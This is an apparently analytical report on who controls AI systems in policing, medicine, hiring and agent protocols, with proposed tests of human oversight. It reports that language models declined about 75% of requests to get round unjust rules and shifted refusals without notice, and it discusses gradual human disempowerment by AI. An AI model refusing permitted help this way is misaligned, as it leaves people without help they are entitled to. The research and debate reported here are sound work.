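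The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025 and found that it doesn't keep the first draft. Once the officer has exported the report, nobody can compare it with the draft to see which parts the system wrote. Axon promotes the program's audit log as a way to track its use, but EFF could learn little about how officers used the program from the example logs it obtained.

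In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon said that an officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains fully responsible for it. The company also said that police have long saved only the final report. That is a fair description, but officers used to write the first drafts themselves, so discarding one didn't hide what another contributor had written.

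Suppose a police report includes a sentence about a man reaching for his waistband. Draft One works only from the audio transcript, so it can't detect the movement itself. If the sentence is in the first draft, a lawyer can check whether anyone on the recording mentioned it. If nobody did, the system fabricated it and the officer didn't remove it. If the sentence appears only in the final report, the officer added it, and the lawyer can ask what the officer remembers. Without the first draft, an officer can blame the software for a false statement or claim to have written a sentence they never considered, and nobody can easily prove otherwise.

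Since January 2026, California has required police to keep AI-written first drafts of reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 524, in October 2025. Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, a report written wholly or partly with AI must disclose this, name each program used and carry the officer's signature. The code defines the first draft as the initial document that AI produces alone. According to a California State Senate press release, police departments must keep it for as long as the final report and must also identify the footage used. EFF, which supported the bill, notes that the law also bars vendors from selling or sharing the information police give to the AI.

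The first draft is evidence of who wrote the words, which is only part of authorship. The officer may have checked an unchanged sentence carefully or never read it. A supervisor could learn more from many reports together, since an officer who changed nothing in 200 drafts is unlikely to have meaningfully written any of them. Even the officer's additions may reflect the draft, if reading it first affected what the officer remembered.

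Prosecutors in King County, Washington, decided not to accept police narratives produced with AI. In a memo quoted by EFF, they said they had concerns about current products but hoped to rely on such reports in future. Refusing these narratives is a simpler way to protect officers' authorship, but prosecutors then have to find out whether an officer used AI.

### Explaining a proof

A mathematician who uses AI can end up in the fourth doctor's position, with a correct proof that they could not have written and may not understand. Checking the proof, even by computer, doesn't show whether the person whose name is on it can explain it.

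A journal or conference could ask an author to explain the work on video, which would test whether the author can give reasons. It wouldn't show who decided what the paper says, since a diligent person can learn to explain a proof that came entirely from a model. A prepared talk is also easier to get through than an hour of questions.

The name on such a paper also affects what readers can find out. From the name of the company that built the model, they would learn whom to hold responsible, but not who understands the proof. If the model were listed, they would know where the argument came from, much as they do when the first draft of a police report is saved. Walton would not count the listed model as an author, because present systems can't answer for what they produce, but leaves open whether a future system could. If only humans were credited, readers would have a person to question,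 provided that person could explain the proof, but they might not learn how much of the work a model did unless the paper disclosed that separately.

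## Who can change the default for everyone

A note that software drafted can still be a careful doctor's own work. But the company that makes the software can change how it drafts notes for every doctor who uses it, often without telling them. *Concentration of control* means that a few organisations can change what a system does for everyone who depends on it.

### Control and market share

Market share is a poor guide to control. Suppose twelve companies each sell AI scribes to a twelfth of a country's hospitals, and all twelve products run on the same model. The model's provider can change how the scribes write notes in every hospital with one update, even though the market for scribes looks competitive.

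An organisation can also dominate a field without controlling it. Volunteers maintain EasyList, a set of rules that many ad blockers rely on to recognise adverts. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) explain in *Agentic AI* that anyone could read the list, and anyone who disagreed with the maintainers could argue for a change or copy the list and maintain a different version.

Control therefore depends on who can change a system that others rely on, and on who can object and get the change reversed. Those with reason to object include the people the system is used to make decisions about, who usually aren't customers and can't switch to another provider.

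### How a provider changes a system

A provider can withdraw a model. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, said it got less than five days' notice. OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf.

Prices can have the same effect as a ban. In 2023 the discussion site Reddit began charging outside developers for access to its data. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, closed the app after estimating that access would cost $20 million a year.

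*Usage policies* define what customers may do with a model. A deployer that wants to do something else has to persuade the provider to allow it or find another model. *Protocols*, the rules by which programs communicate, can rule out a feature for every product that depends on them.

Finally, a provider can *update* a model. Updates are the hardest of these changes to notice, because the product may keep its name and nobody has to sign anything.

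#### Unannounced changes in what models will say

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system to detect such changes. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. About every two weeks in the summer of 2025, they asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat each page. They used the same version of each page every time, so any change in the answers had to come from the models or chance.

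In September, GPT-5 declined 1.2% of requests to repeat a page, and the older GPT-4.1 declined 3.9%. But the rates for particular topics sometimes changed quickly. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1 went from declining 20% of pages about Israel's global image to declining 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5 went from repeating every page on abortion to declining 20% of them, and GPT-4.1 soon reached 30%. OpenAI had not announced a change on either subject.

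The abortion figures depend on only two pages for GPT-5 and three for GPT-4.1, and a model can answer the same request differently each time, so Dai and colleagues repeated some requests 100 times. They got a refusal every time for "History of abortion" and never for an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". However, GPT-4.1 also refused 75 times out of 100 to repeat "Anti-abortion movements", a page it had repeated in the regular checks. The researchers concluded that the increase was probably real, but a single check can miss a change or suggest one that didn't happen.

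They could only speculate about the reasons, such as a Texas bill on abortion medication that was in the news that week. GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70% of its refusals, and refusing to repeat a long page word for word is different from refusing to discuss its subject. Still, a school that had built a homework tool on GPT-4.1 could have found in September that the tool handled some subjects differently, even though the school had changed nothing.

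#### Whether a model will help someone get round a rule

A provider's training also affects how a model responds to people who want to break a rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 1,290 invented requests. In most, the user had a good reason to break the rule. The rule might be unjust, come from someone with no authority to make it, or apply unfairly to that user. A smaller control group concerned fair rules. The rule-makers included governments, landlords, employers and algorithmic systems.

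The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven developers. Another AI model classified the answers without being told which model had written them. Its judgments of whether an answer helped closely matched those of two human reviewers.

The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests about bad rules, a pattern the paper calls "blind refusal". They made some distinction between bad and fair rules, helping with 24.6% of requests about bad rules and 4.2% of those about fair ones. Even among requests that didn't call for potentially dangerous knowledge, they declined 59.6%. They often discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed and then declined anyway.

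A small version of GPT-5.4 helped with the smallest share of requests to get round bad rules, 7.7%, and Grok 4 helped with the largest, 58.0%. But Grok 4 also helped with 33.5% of requests to get round fair rules. That gap of about 25 percentage points is only slightly above the average of 20, so Grok 4 was mainly more permissive and not much better at telling fair rules from bad ones.

The 75.4% figure makes the findings look more worrying for contestability than they are. Pattison and colleagues deliberately left out requests for help with drafting a complaint or consulting a lawyer. When a user asked for a way round a rule and the model suggested a formal appeal, they counted that as declining. Such advice is often sensible, particularly because a model in real use has only the user's account. The study also used only obvious injustices, and developers have since released newer models.

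A training decision can affect many people. If most tenants in a country ask the same assistant about an unfair housing rule, the assistant's provider has a lot of influence over how many of them find a way around the rule.

### When every employer uses the same system

Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects qualified applicants 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject this applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same system with the same settings, and it makes the same decision each time, the chance is one in five.

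If ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, each applicant gets two wrong rejections on average, whether the employers use the same system or separate systems that make independent errors. Using the same system raises the proportion of qualified applicants who face no wrong rejections from about 11% to 80%, but the other 20% are rejected by all ten employers. That does much more harm than being rejected by two, because most people need only one job.

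The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. They showed in 2021 that it can also hurt employers, who may hire weaker candidates overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each used before.

Buying from different providers helps only if their systems make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they were from different companies.

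Even partial correlation between systems' errors can greatly increase the share of qualified applicants whom every employer rejects. Suppose 10% of qualified applicants have unusual CVs, and each system wrongly rejects them 90% of the time and other qualified applicants about 12% of the time. The average error rate is still 20%. If ten employers use ten different systems that otherwise make independent errors, all ten reject about one qualified applicant in 29. Almost all of those applicants have unusual CVs.

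#### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known lawsuit over shared hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its system. In 2024 the court let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed other applicants to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the court also let claims under California law go ahead, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

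On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's arguments that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each employer chooses whether to turn on the AI features and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated.

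If Workday is right about the settings, its customers are less of a monoculture than their number suggests. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, but only 112 of the roughly 600 employers covered by the applicants' declarations had turned on one of the disputed features. Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers with and without those features turned on. This supports Workday only weakly, because most applications to most employers end that way.

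The case also shows how hard it is to challenge a pattern across employers. A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software scored the application, and an appeal to one employer wouldn't reveal what the others did. If each employer is legally responsible only for its own decisions, there may be nobody responsible for the combined effect.

### What happened to four earlier technologies

AI agents could act for people in many areas, such as choosing a supplier or filtering a news feed. Gamba and colleagues compared the histories of four older technologies that came with similar promises, to find out who ended up deciding what each technology could do.

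| Technology | Early ways to challenge it | What changed | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blockers | Anyone could dispute or copy the public filter lists | Google limited Chrome extensions and enforced an industry standard for adverts | Full blocking often requires a different browser |
| Spam filters | Senders could dispute their place on public blocklists | Large email companies moved to private classifiers | Inboxes are cleaner, but blocked senders may not learn why |
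| Recommender systems | Almost none, because platforms controlled them from the start | YouTube began to optimise for viewing time instead of clicks | EU law requires an option without profiling, but early audits found limited compliance |
| Robo-advisers (automated investment advice) | Financial law already protected clients' interests | Companies kept discretion over questionnaires and default funds | Clients with the same risk label can get very different investments |

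Gamba and colleagues argue that companies and industry groups repeatedly turned questions that people could dispute into technical settings. They call this *depoliticization*. For example, when Google limited how many filtering rules a Chrome extension may load, it also limited which adverts people could block. Most people can have an opinion about which adverts they should be able to block, but far fewer have one about the number of filtering rules.

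The comparison suggests three conditions that let people challenge a system collectively:

- *Public observability.* People can get the information they need without the company's help. Anyone can see which web addresses serve adverts, but only a large email company can see what millions of users mark as spam.
- *Independent infrastructure.* People can act on that information using something the company doesn't control, such as a rival browser.
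- *Governance that allows challenge.* There is a formal way to dispute a decision, like the public comments and court review that apply to US financial regulation.

The best evidence is for independent infrastructure. The ad blocker uBlock Origin uses the same public lists, maintained by the same people, in different browsers. After Google replaced the interface that Chrome extensions used, uBlock Origin kept its full abilities on Firefox, which had retained the old interface, but not on Chrome. The difference therefore came from the browsers.

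#### Cleaner inboxes and less say over filtering

Volunteer groups such as Spamhaus and SpamCop published blocklists of internet addresses that sent spam. The lists sometimes blocked whole regions unfairly, but their criteria were reasonably clear and senders could ask to be removed. From the mid-2000s, criminals sent spam through huge networks of hijacked home computers. Large email companies responded with classifiers trained on many customers' messages, and much less spam reached people's inboxes.

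Small senders lost much of their ability to dispute spam filtering. A charity whose newsletter goes to spam may never find out why. M3AAWG, the main industry group setting email delivery standards, restricts its membership and doesn't publish its proceedings. Gamba and colleagues conclude that individual results improved while the organised capacity to challenge filtering collapsed.

Surveys of satisfied users would miss this loss. AI scribes could likewise write better notes every year while patients and doctors have less and less say over what the notes include.

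#### Other explanations

An arms race could also explain the history of spam filtering, since public lists could not keep up with industrial spammers and better classifiers replaced them. Gamba and colleagues accept that filtering improved, but say they can't tell from their cases whether the improvement required giving up the ability to challenge the filtering. Secrecy also has a purpose, since telling a blocked sender what triggered the filter would help spammers too. But that is a better argument for keeping the criteria secret than for having no independent appeal, because an outside examiner could check a decision confidentially.

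Google defended its changes to Chrome on grounds of security and speed. The old interface gave broad powers to every extension, including malicious ones, and one study found that about 90% of EasyList's rules for blocking web requests went unused in typical browsing. Those are good reasons for a redesign, but Google sells adverts, so it may also have an interest in weaker ad blockers.

User preference is a poor explanation for which recommender systems won, because people never had a choice between ways of ranking the same platform's content. *Regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains influence over its own regulator, may explain more about robo-advisers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed extending conflict-of-interest rules to advisers' algorithms, then withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry objected. Gamba and colleagues use this regulator as a model of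 governance that allows challenge, but companies can evidently use the same channels to block protections for their clients.

Four cases are also too few to show which of the three conditions are necessary, because there are eight possible combinations of conditions being present or absent. The researchers derived the conditions from the cases they explain, so they need new cases to test them. It would count against their account if people had sustained a collective challenge for years without these conditions, or had easily regained the ability to challenge after losing it.

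The cases are mainly American and European, and the study does not measure the capacity to challenge numerically. "Collapsed" may be too strong a word for the spam case, since Spamhaus still publishes blocklists and lets senders request removal. The three conditions are therefore more useful as warning signs than as a way to predict what will happen to AI agents.

#### The protocol that connects AI agents

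Gamba and colleagues see some of those signs in the Model Context Protocol, which lets AI agents use outside services such as a calendar or a hospital's booking system. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it within months. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation. Industry governance came much sooner than in the earlier cases. EasyList had existed for five years before an ad-blocking company introduced paid exceptions, and the public blocklists had existed for eight years before M3AAWG.

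Anyone can read the protocol, propose changes and run software that uses it, and the maintainers publish notes of their meetings. But the foundation's governing board controls its budget, strategic investments and membership criteria, and the board consists of major paying members, including Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. User groups have no formal seat, and people harmed by a technical decision have no procedure for contesting it.

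Suppose a patient wants her own AI agent to check the notes that her hospital's scribe writes about her. Even if the hospital makes its records available through the protocol, the company that hosts her agent may not let it connect to the hospital's server. She could run an agent herself, but only if she had the skills and equipment.

Gamba and colleagues want user representatives to have formal standing and people to be able to challenge technical decisions that harm users. They also propose letting outsiders inspect what agents do and imposing a duty to users like the one a financial adviser owes clients. Inspection would need limits because an agent's records could reveal a lot about its user. Seats for user groups would help only if those groups could afford people with the time and expertise to fill them.

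The comparison with Chrome is imperfect because Google can change its browser alone, whereas anyone may copy and modify the Model Context Protocol, and the board's formal powers concern money and membership more than technical details. However, a modified protocol is of little use if the most popular agents don't support it. The protocol is still young, and the foundation could add a complaints procedure more easily now than after thousands of organisations have built around the present rules.

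### The case for central control

If an AI scribe starts recording "no chest pain" as "chest pain", a central provider can fix the fault in every hospital overnight. If 400 hospitals each ran their own modified version, some would probably still have the fault a year later. Central control can also improve quality, as it did with spam filters, because a large provider can learn from far more data than any one customer has. A regulator can also investigate one company more easily than 400 hospital IT departments.

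When a single provider serves every hospital, a faulty update can reach all of them overnight. The data that improves the service may be unavailable to anyone who wants to check it. The provider is accountable only if somebody can make it answer for its decisions, and Workday argues in its defence that hundreds of employers made the decisions instead.

Providers can reduce the first risk without giving up central control. If a provider sent each update to 5% of the 400 hospitals first, a fault that staff noticed quickly would affect 20 of them. Customers could also have the right to advance notice and to keep the old version for a while, except when a security problem is urgent. These measures would protect deployers more than patients, who would still need a way to object.

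### The US defence department and Anthropic

In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic fought over who should set the limits on a system already in use. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

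Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused in February. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged two designations in court. In August, Judge Lin set one aside, finding that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a broader law from 2018.

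Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" for Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that only the company's conduct mattered legally. On this reasoning, ordinary updates give a provider significant control over even the most powerful customer. A customer could avoid that control by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, but would miss out on improvements.

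The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces limits on how its product is used. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the government's terms and being labelled a threat. Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

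The department had much more power to refuse than most deployers have. It could order an exit within six months and require its contractors to leave too. Few hospital groups could do that, given the switching costs.

The Americans the military might put under surveillance had no say in the contract. Anthropic's terms gave them some protection, but the company could have dropped those terms, and the government could look for a supplier that didn't impose them. A provider and a state can restrain each other without giving decision subjects any power of their own.

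### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without any company, government or AI system seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs.

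A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies depends less on whether its citizens are educated and able to work. Economic and political changes can also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder to pass laws that protect people's economic power. A company that holds back may lose business to one that doesn't, so even the heads of AI companies may be unable to stop the process alone.

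One reply is that people can have power without working. They can vote, own shares and use AI advisers that serve their interests. Retired people, for example, are politically influential in many democracies. That is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but retired people's influence developed in societies that also needed workers. It is less clear that voting rights and property would be secure if hardly anyone's work mattered.

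*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes delegating decisions from losing power permanently. People who delegate a great deal to AI may still have effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone arguing that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain how people would lose all three.

Kulveit and colleagues give a plausible account of how that could happen, but little direct evidence that it will. Lock-in and the history of spam filtering lend some support to parts of their argument. They show that people can lose alternatives and ways to object while a service improves, but not that such losses would spread across a whole society or become permanent.

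### AI companies on ceding decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). Supporters compare this to driving, saying that people should drive much less if self-driving cars prove safer.

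The companies and their leaders took the following positions:

- *Anthropic.* A spokesperson said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI.
- *Meta.* Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".
- *OpenAI.* Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, who leads its strategic futures team, said that many people in AI safety circles expect humans to give up control to AI, which he calls the "silent consensus". He added that only some of them think this would be good. In Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the team's blog describes its posts as authors' personal views, not company positions.
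- *Microsoft.* Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei's criticism of rivals' slogans, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, repeated his prediction that humans will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI, though he was not necessarily recommending this.

Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he called "a terrible idea", and letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". But in February he had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times,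 2026) notes that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks. Those remarks fit his new position if he meant decisions like when a car should brake, but not if he meant who gets medical care.

The distinction between governing and carrying out tasks is less clear once a system becomes the default. Sorting CVs for one employer is a task, but if thousands of employers use the same sorter with the same settings, whoever sets the defaults is making something close to a hiring policy for the whole sector without a vote.

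Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. It is fair to judge companies, including Anthropic, by whether their products match what they say. None of these statements gives patients or job applicants a way to object when a provider changes a model. The companies also had commercial reasons to reassure the public, and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before.

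On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Such checks would go further than AI companies' own assurances, but countries would still have to agree on who could carry them out and whether providers would have to act on the results.

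## Testing for these powers before wide use

The independent checks that Burnham wants would do most good before a system spreads, while people can still change it cheaply. That is also when they know least about what it will do, which is Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge's advice was to rely less on forecasts and to prefer choices that leave room for mistakes. *The Social Control of Technology* sets out four criteria for decisions made in ignorance:

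- *Corrigibility.* If the decision is wrong, people can find out quickly and put it right at little expense.
- *Controllability.* People can change how the system behaves while it is in use.
- *Flexibility.* The decision leaves other options open.
- *Insensitivity to error.* The result is tolerable even if the decision turns out to be wrong.

Suppose a hospital group is choosing between two AI scribes, either of which might turn out to do £20,000 of harm a month (all figures are invented). With scribe A, the group would notice the harm in two months and could remove the scribe in one more month for £50,000, so the mistake would cost £110,000 in total. With scribe B, noticing the harm would take a year, and removing the scribe would take another year and cost £500,000, bringing the total to £980,000.

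If B brings £100,000 more in benefits than A, it is the better choice only when the chance of harm is below about 11%. Nobody knows that chance at the outset, so A is the better choice under Collingridge's criteria. If the harm never appears, the group gives up £100,000 by choosing A.

The four powers help an organisation meet these criteria. When patients refuse an AI scribe, staff keep using another way of taking notes, and when patients contest a note, the hospital learns of mistakes its staff missed. A hospital that tests for the powers also learns how easily it could reverse its decision to use the scribe.

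### What existing assessments ask

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require some deployers of high-risk systems to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not normally cover a private employer that sorts CVs with AI, although the Act classes this use as high-risk.

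AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists six things the deployer has to cover: the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, the groups affected, the risks to them, the human oversight measures, and what it will do if harm occurs, including its arrangements for complaints. The last two relate to correction and contestability, but the deployer only has to describe its arrangements. The list does not include whether people can refuse the system or whether staff can give reasons for what they sign.

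The deployer then sends the results to a national authority and updates them if it thinks something has changed. The 2026 amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, lets the deployer reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment. This saves work, but an assessment written to protect personal data may contain little about how to run an appeal.

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in five countries and found that many could not systematically assess or reduce risks to rights. Many providers named human oversight as their safeguard, so they can list a reviewer in an assessment as the answer to a risk without evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

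Canada's federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. Some risk questions cover how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, which is close to Collingridge's concern. Others cover consultation, records and the process for challenging a decision. Departments answer the questions when design begins and again before launch, then publish the result.

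The score puts each project at one of four impact levels. Suppose a project gets 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool lowers the risk score by 15%. The project then scores 45% and drops to Level II. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a person to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. Good answers about data quality and privacy could therefore remove the requirement for a human decision.

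The tool also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it makes a project look safer the less its designers know about it, which is nearly the reverse of Collingridge's advice.

The directive requires very little of projects at the lowest level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system in employment insurance list no requirement for peer review, notice or direct human involvement in decisions. Projects at the three higher levels need a peer review, in which reviewers assess the questionnaire and its supporting documents (Government of Canada, 2025). The reviewers don't have to watch anyone use the system.

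The US memo M-25-21 goes further towards testing. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, federal agencies must test what OMB calls "high-impact AI" before deploying it, in a way that simulates expected real-world outcomes. The memo presumes AI to be high-impact if it affects patients' diagnosis or treatment. Agencies must also train staff and monitor results. But the memo dropped the opt-out, so an agency could pass every test without letting anyone refuse the AI.

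*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) provides a more detailed instrument, combining questions from five existing frameworks, including Canada's, into a set of 245. It sorts them under Australia's eight AI ethics principles, including contestability, which calls for a timely process through which people can challenge a system's use or its results. But most of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and Lee and colleagues warn that this could encourage a "checkbox mentality" unless assessors also ask for evidence. An insurer that settles appeals in a week and one that takes a year could both truthfully answer that they have an appeals process.

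Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes something closer to a licence. Assessors would score a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, control and auditability. A regulator would set thresholds for each use, and the system would have to reach every one. Suppose the threshold is 70 and a system scores 95 on four dimensions but only 40 on control, because staff can't reliably stop it. Its average is 84, but it doesn't get a licence. (For this to work, a high score for risk has to mean that the risk is low.)

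Saparning's control score would cover correction fairly well, since it concerns whether people can override a system or shut it down. Good records would help people contest decisions. But a system could score highly on all five dimensions even if patients had no way to refuse it.

### Descriptions and behaviour

Most of the instruments above rely heavily on documents. These are useful for finding out who is responsible for what and whether anyone has thought about a risk, but they are weaker evidence that a tired doctor will notice a wrong dose. Similarly, reading a building's evacuation plan won't reveal a locked fire door, but a fire drill will.

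Two recent measures come closer to assessing the four powers. Catarina Moreira and colleagues proposed the Contestability Assessment Scale in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025). It combines more than twenty criteria on the interface, the technology, the legal process and the organisation's workflow into one score. This makes systems easy to compare, but a good interface could partly offset, in the total, an appeals office that never answers. Saparning's rule of setting a minimum for each part would prevent this.

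*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, uses simulated requests to measure six behaviours in AI assistants, such as asking clarifying questions, encouraging people to learn and leaving important decisions to them. In these tests, support for human agency was low to moderate and varied widely between developers. More capable models did not consistently score higher.

A hospital could use such a benchmark to choose between models, but it would learn little about whether its own patients have these powers. An assistant may leave a decision to a doctor who has only forty seconds to make it. The hospital also has to test its staff and procedures, and whether it gives staff enough time.

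### Five tests

#### Send patients who decline

The hospital recruits people to pose as patients. Pairs of them book similar appointments, and one person in each pair asks staff not to use the AI scribe. The hospital then measures the share of those who decline and still get an equivalent appointment, about as soon as their partners, without a penalty.

Researchers have long used paired testers to detect housing discrimination. For a 2012 study, the Urban Institute and the US housing department ran more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Black testers were about as likely as white testers to get an appointment with a rental agent, but they learned about 11% fewer available homes. If the researchers had counted only outright refusals, they would have missed most of the difference. A clinic could likewise accept every patient who declines an AI scribe but have shorter conversations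 with them.

The method also works with doctors. In a 2010 study of how well physicians adapted care to patients' circumstances, Saul Weiner and colleagues had actors make 400 unannounced visits to 111 physicians. The physicians had agreed to see some actors without knowing when, which answers most of the ethical objection to deceiving them. Test patients take up appointments that real patients could use, so a hospital should send no more than it needs.

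#### Plant errors

The hospital puts known mistakes into a few drafts and counts how many the reviewers correct. It also has to check how often they introduce errors into correct drafts, because both rates determine whether review removes more errors than it adds.

Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using a method called Threat Image Projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, then reveals that it was a test. Before a note reached the patient's record, a hospital's software would similarly have to remove any planted mistake that the doctor missed.

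Planting too many errors would spoil the test, since people are better at spotting things they see often. If 4% of drafts already contain a mistake, adding one to every 200th draft hardly changes what doctors see. Planting 100 errors at that rate takes 20,000 drafts, which 50 doctors who each write 21 notes a day would get through in about 19 working days. If they caught 60 of the 100, their true detection rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to tell good review from bad.

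#### Follow trial appeals to the end

For this test, the hospital finds records that an independent expert has already judged wrong and helps the patients challenge them through the ordinary channel. It measures the share of records that end up correct and the number of days until every copy is right, including those in the billing system and the referral letter.

Researchers used much the same method in a study of American credit reports that the Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012. They went through credit reports with 1,001 consumers, helped them identify possible errors and encouraged them to file disputes, then obtained new reports to see what had changed. About four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change to their report.

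Because the hospital has helped these patients appeal, the test can measure what happens to people who appeal but not how many patients with an error would never have noticed it or complained.

#### Ask signers to explain or redo a draft

The day after a doctor signs a note, an examiner who has heard the recording asks the doctor why the note includes one detail and leaves out another. The test measures the share of notes for which the doctor can give a reason that fits the consultation. For a second patient, the doctor writes a note without seeing the AI draft, and another doctor compares the note with the draft without knowing which is which.

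British hospitals already use a similar interview to assess trainee doctors. In a *case-based discussion*, a senior doctor asks a trainee to explain the decisions behind an entry the trainee made in a patient's record.

A small experiment at MIT suggests that people who have relied on AI may do poorly on such tests. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked people to write essays and then quote a sentence from them. Of the 18 who had used ChatGPT, 15 could not do so correctly, compared with 2 of the 18 who had written without any tools. But quoting tests memory, and a doctor can forget the wording of a note and still know exactly why it recommends a scan. The examiner should therefore let the doctor reread the note before asking about it.

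A doctor may also invent a plausible explanation on the spot. Asking about omissions makes this harder because the note contains no clues about them. The unaided draft also makes it harder because it shows whether the doctor could have done the work.

#### Run the service without the system

The hospital switches the system off on an announced day and later on an unannounced one. Each time, it measures how many of the usual patients staff can still see with complete notes. A longer drill would also show how many days they can keep this up.

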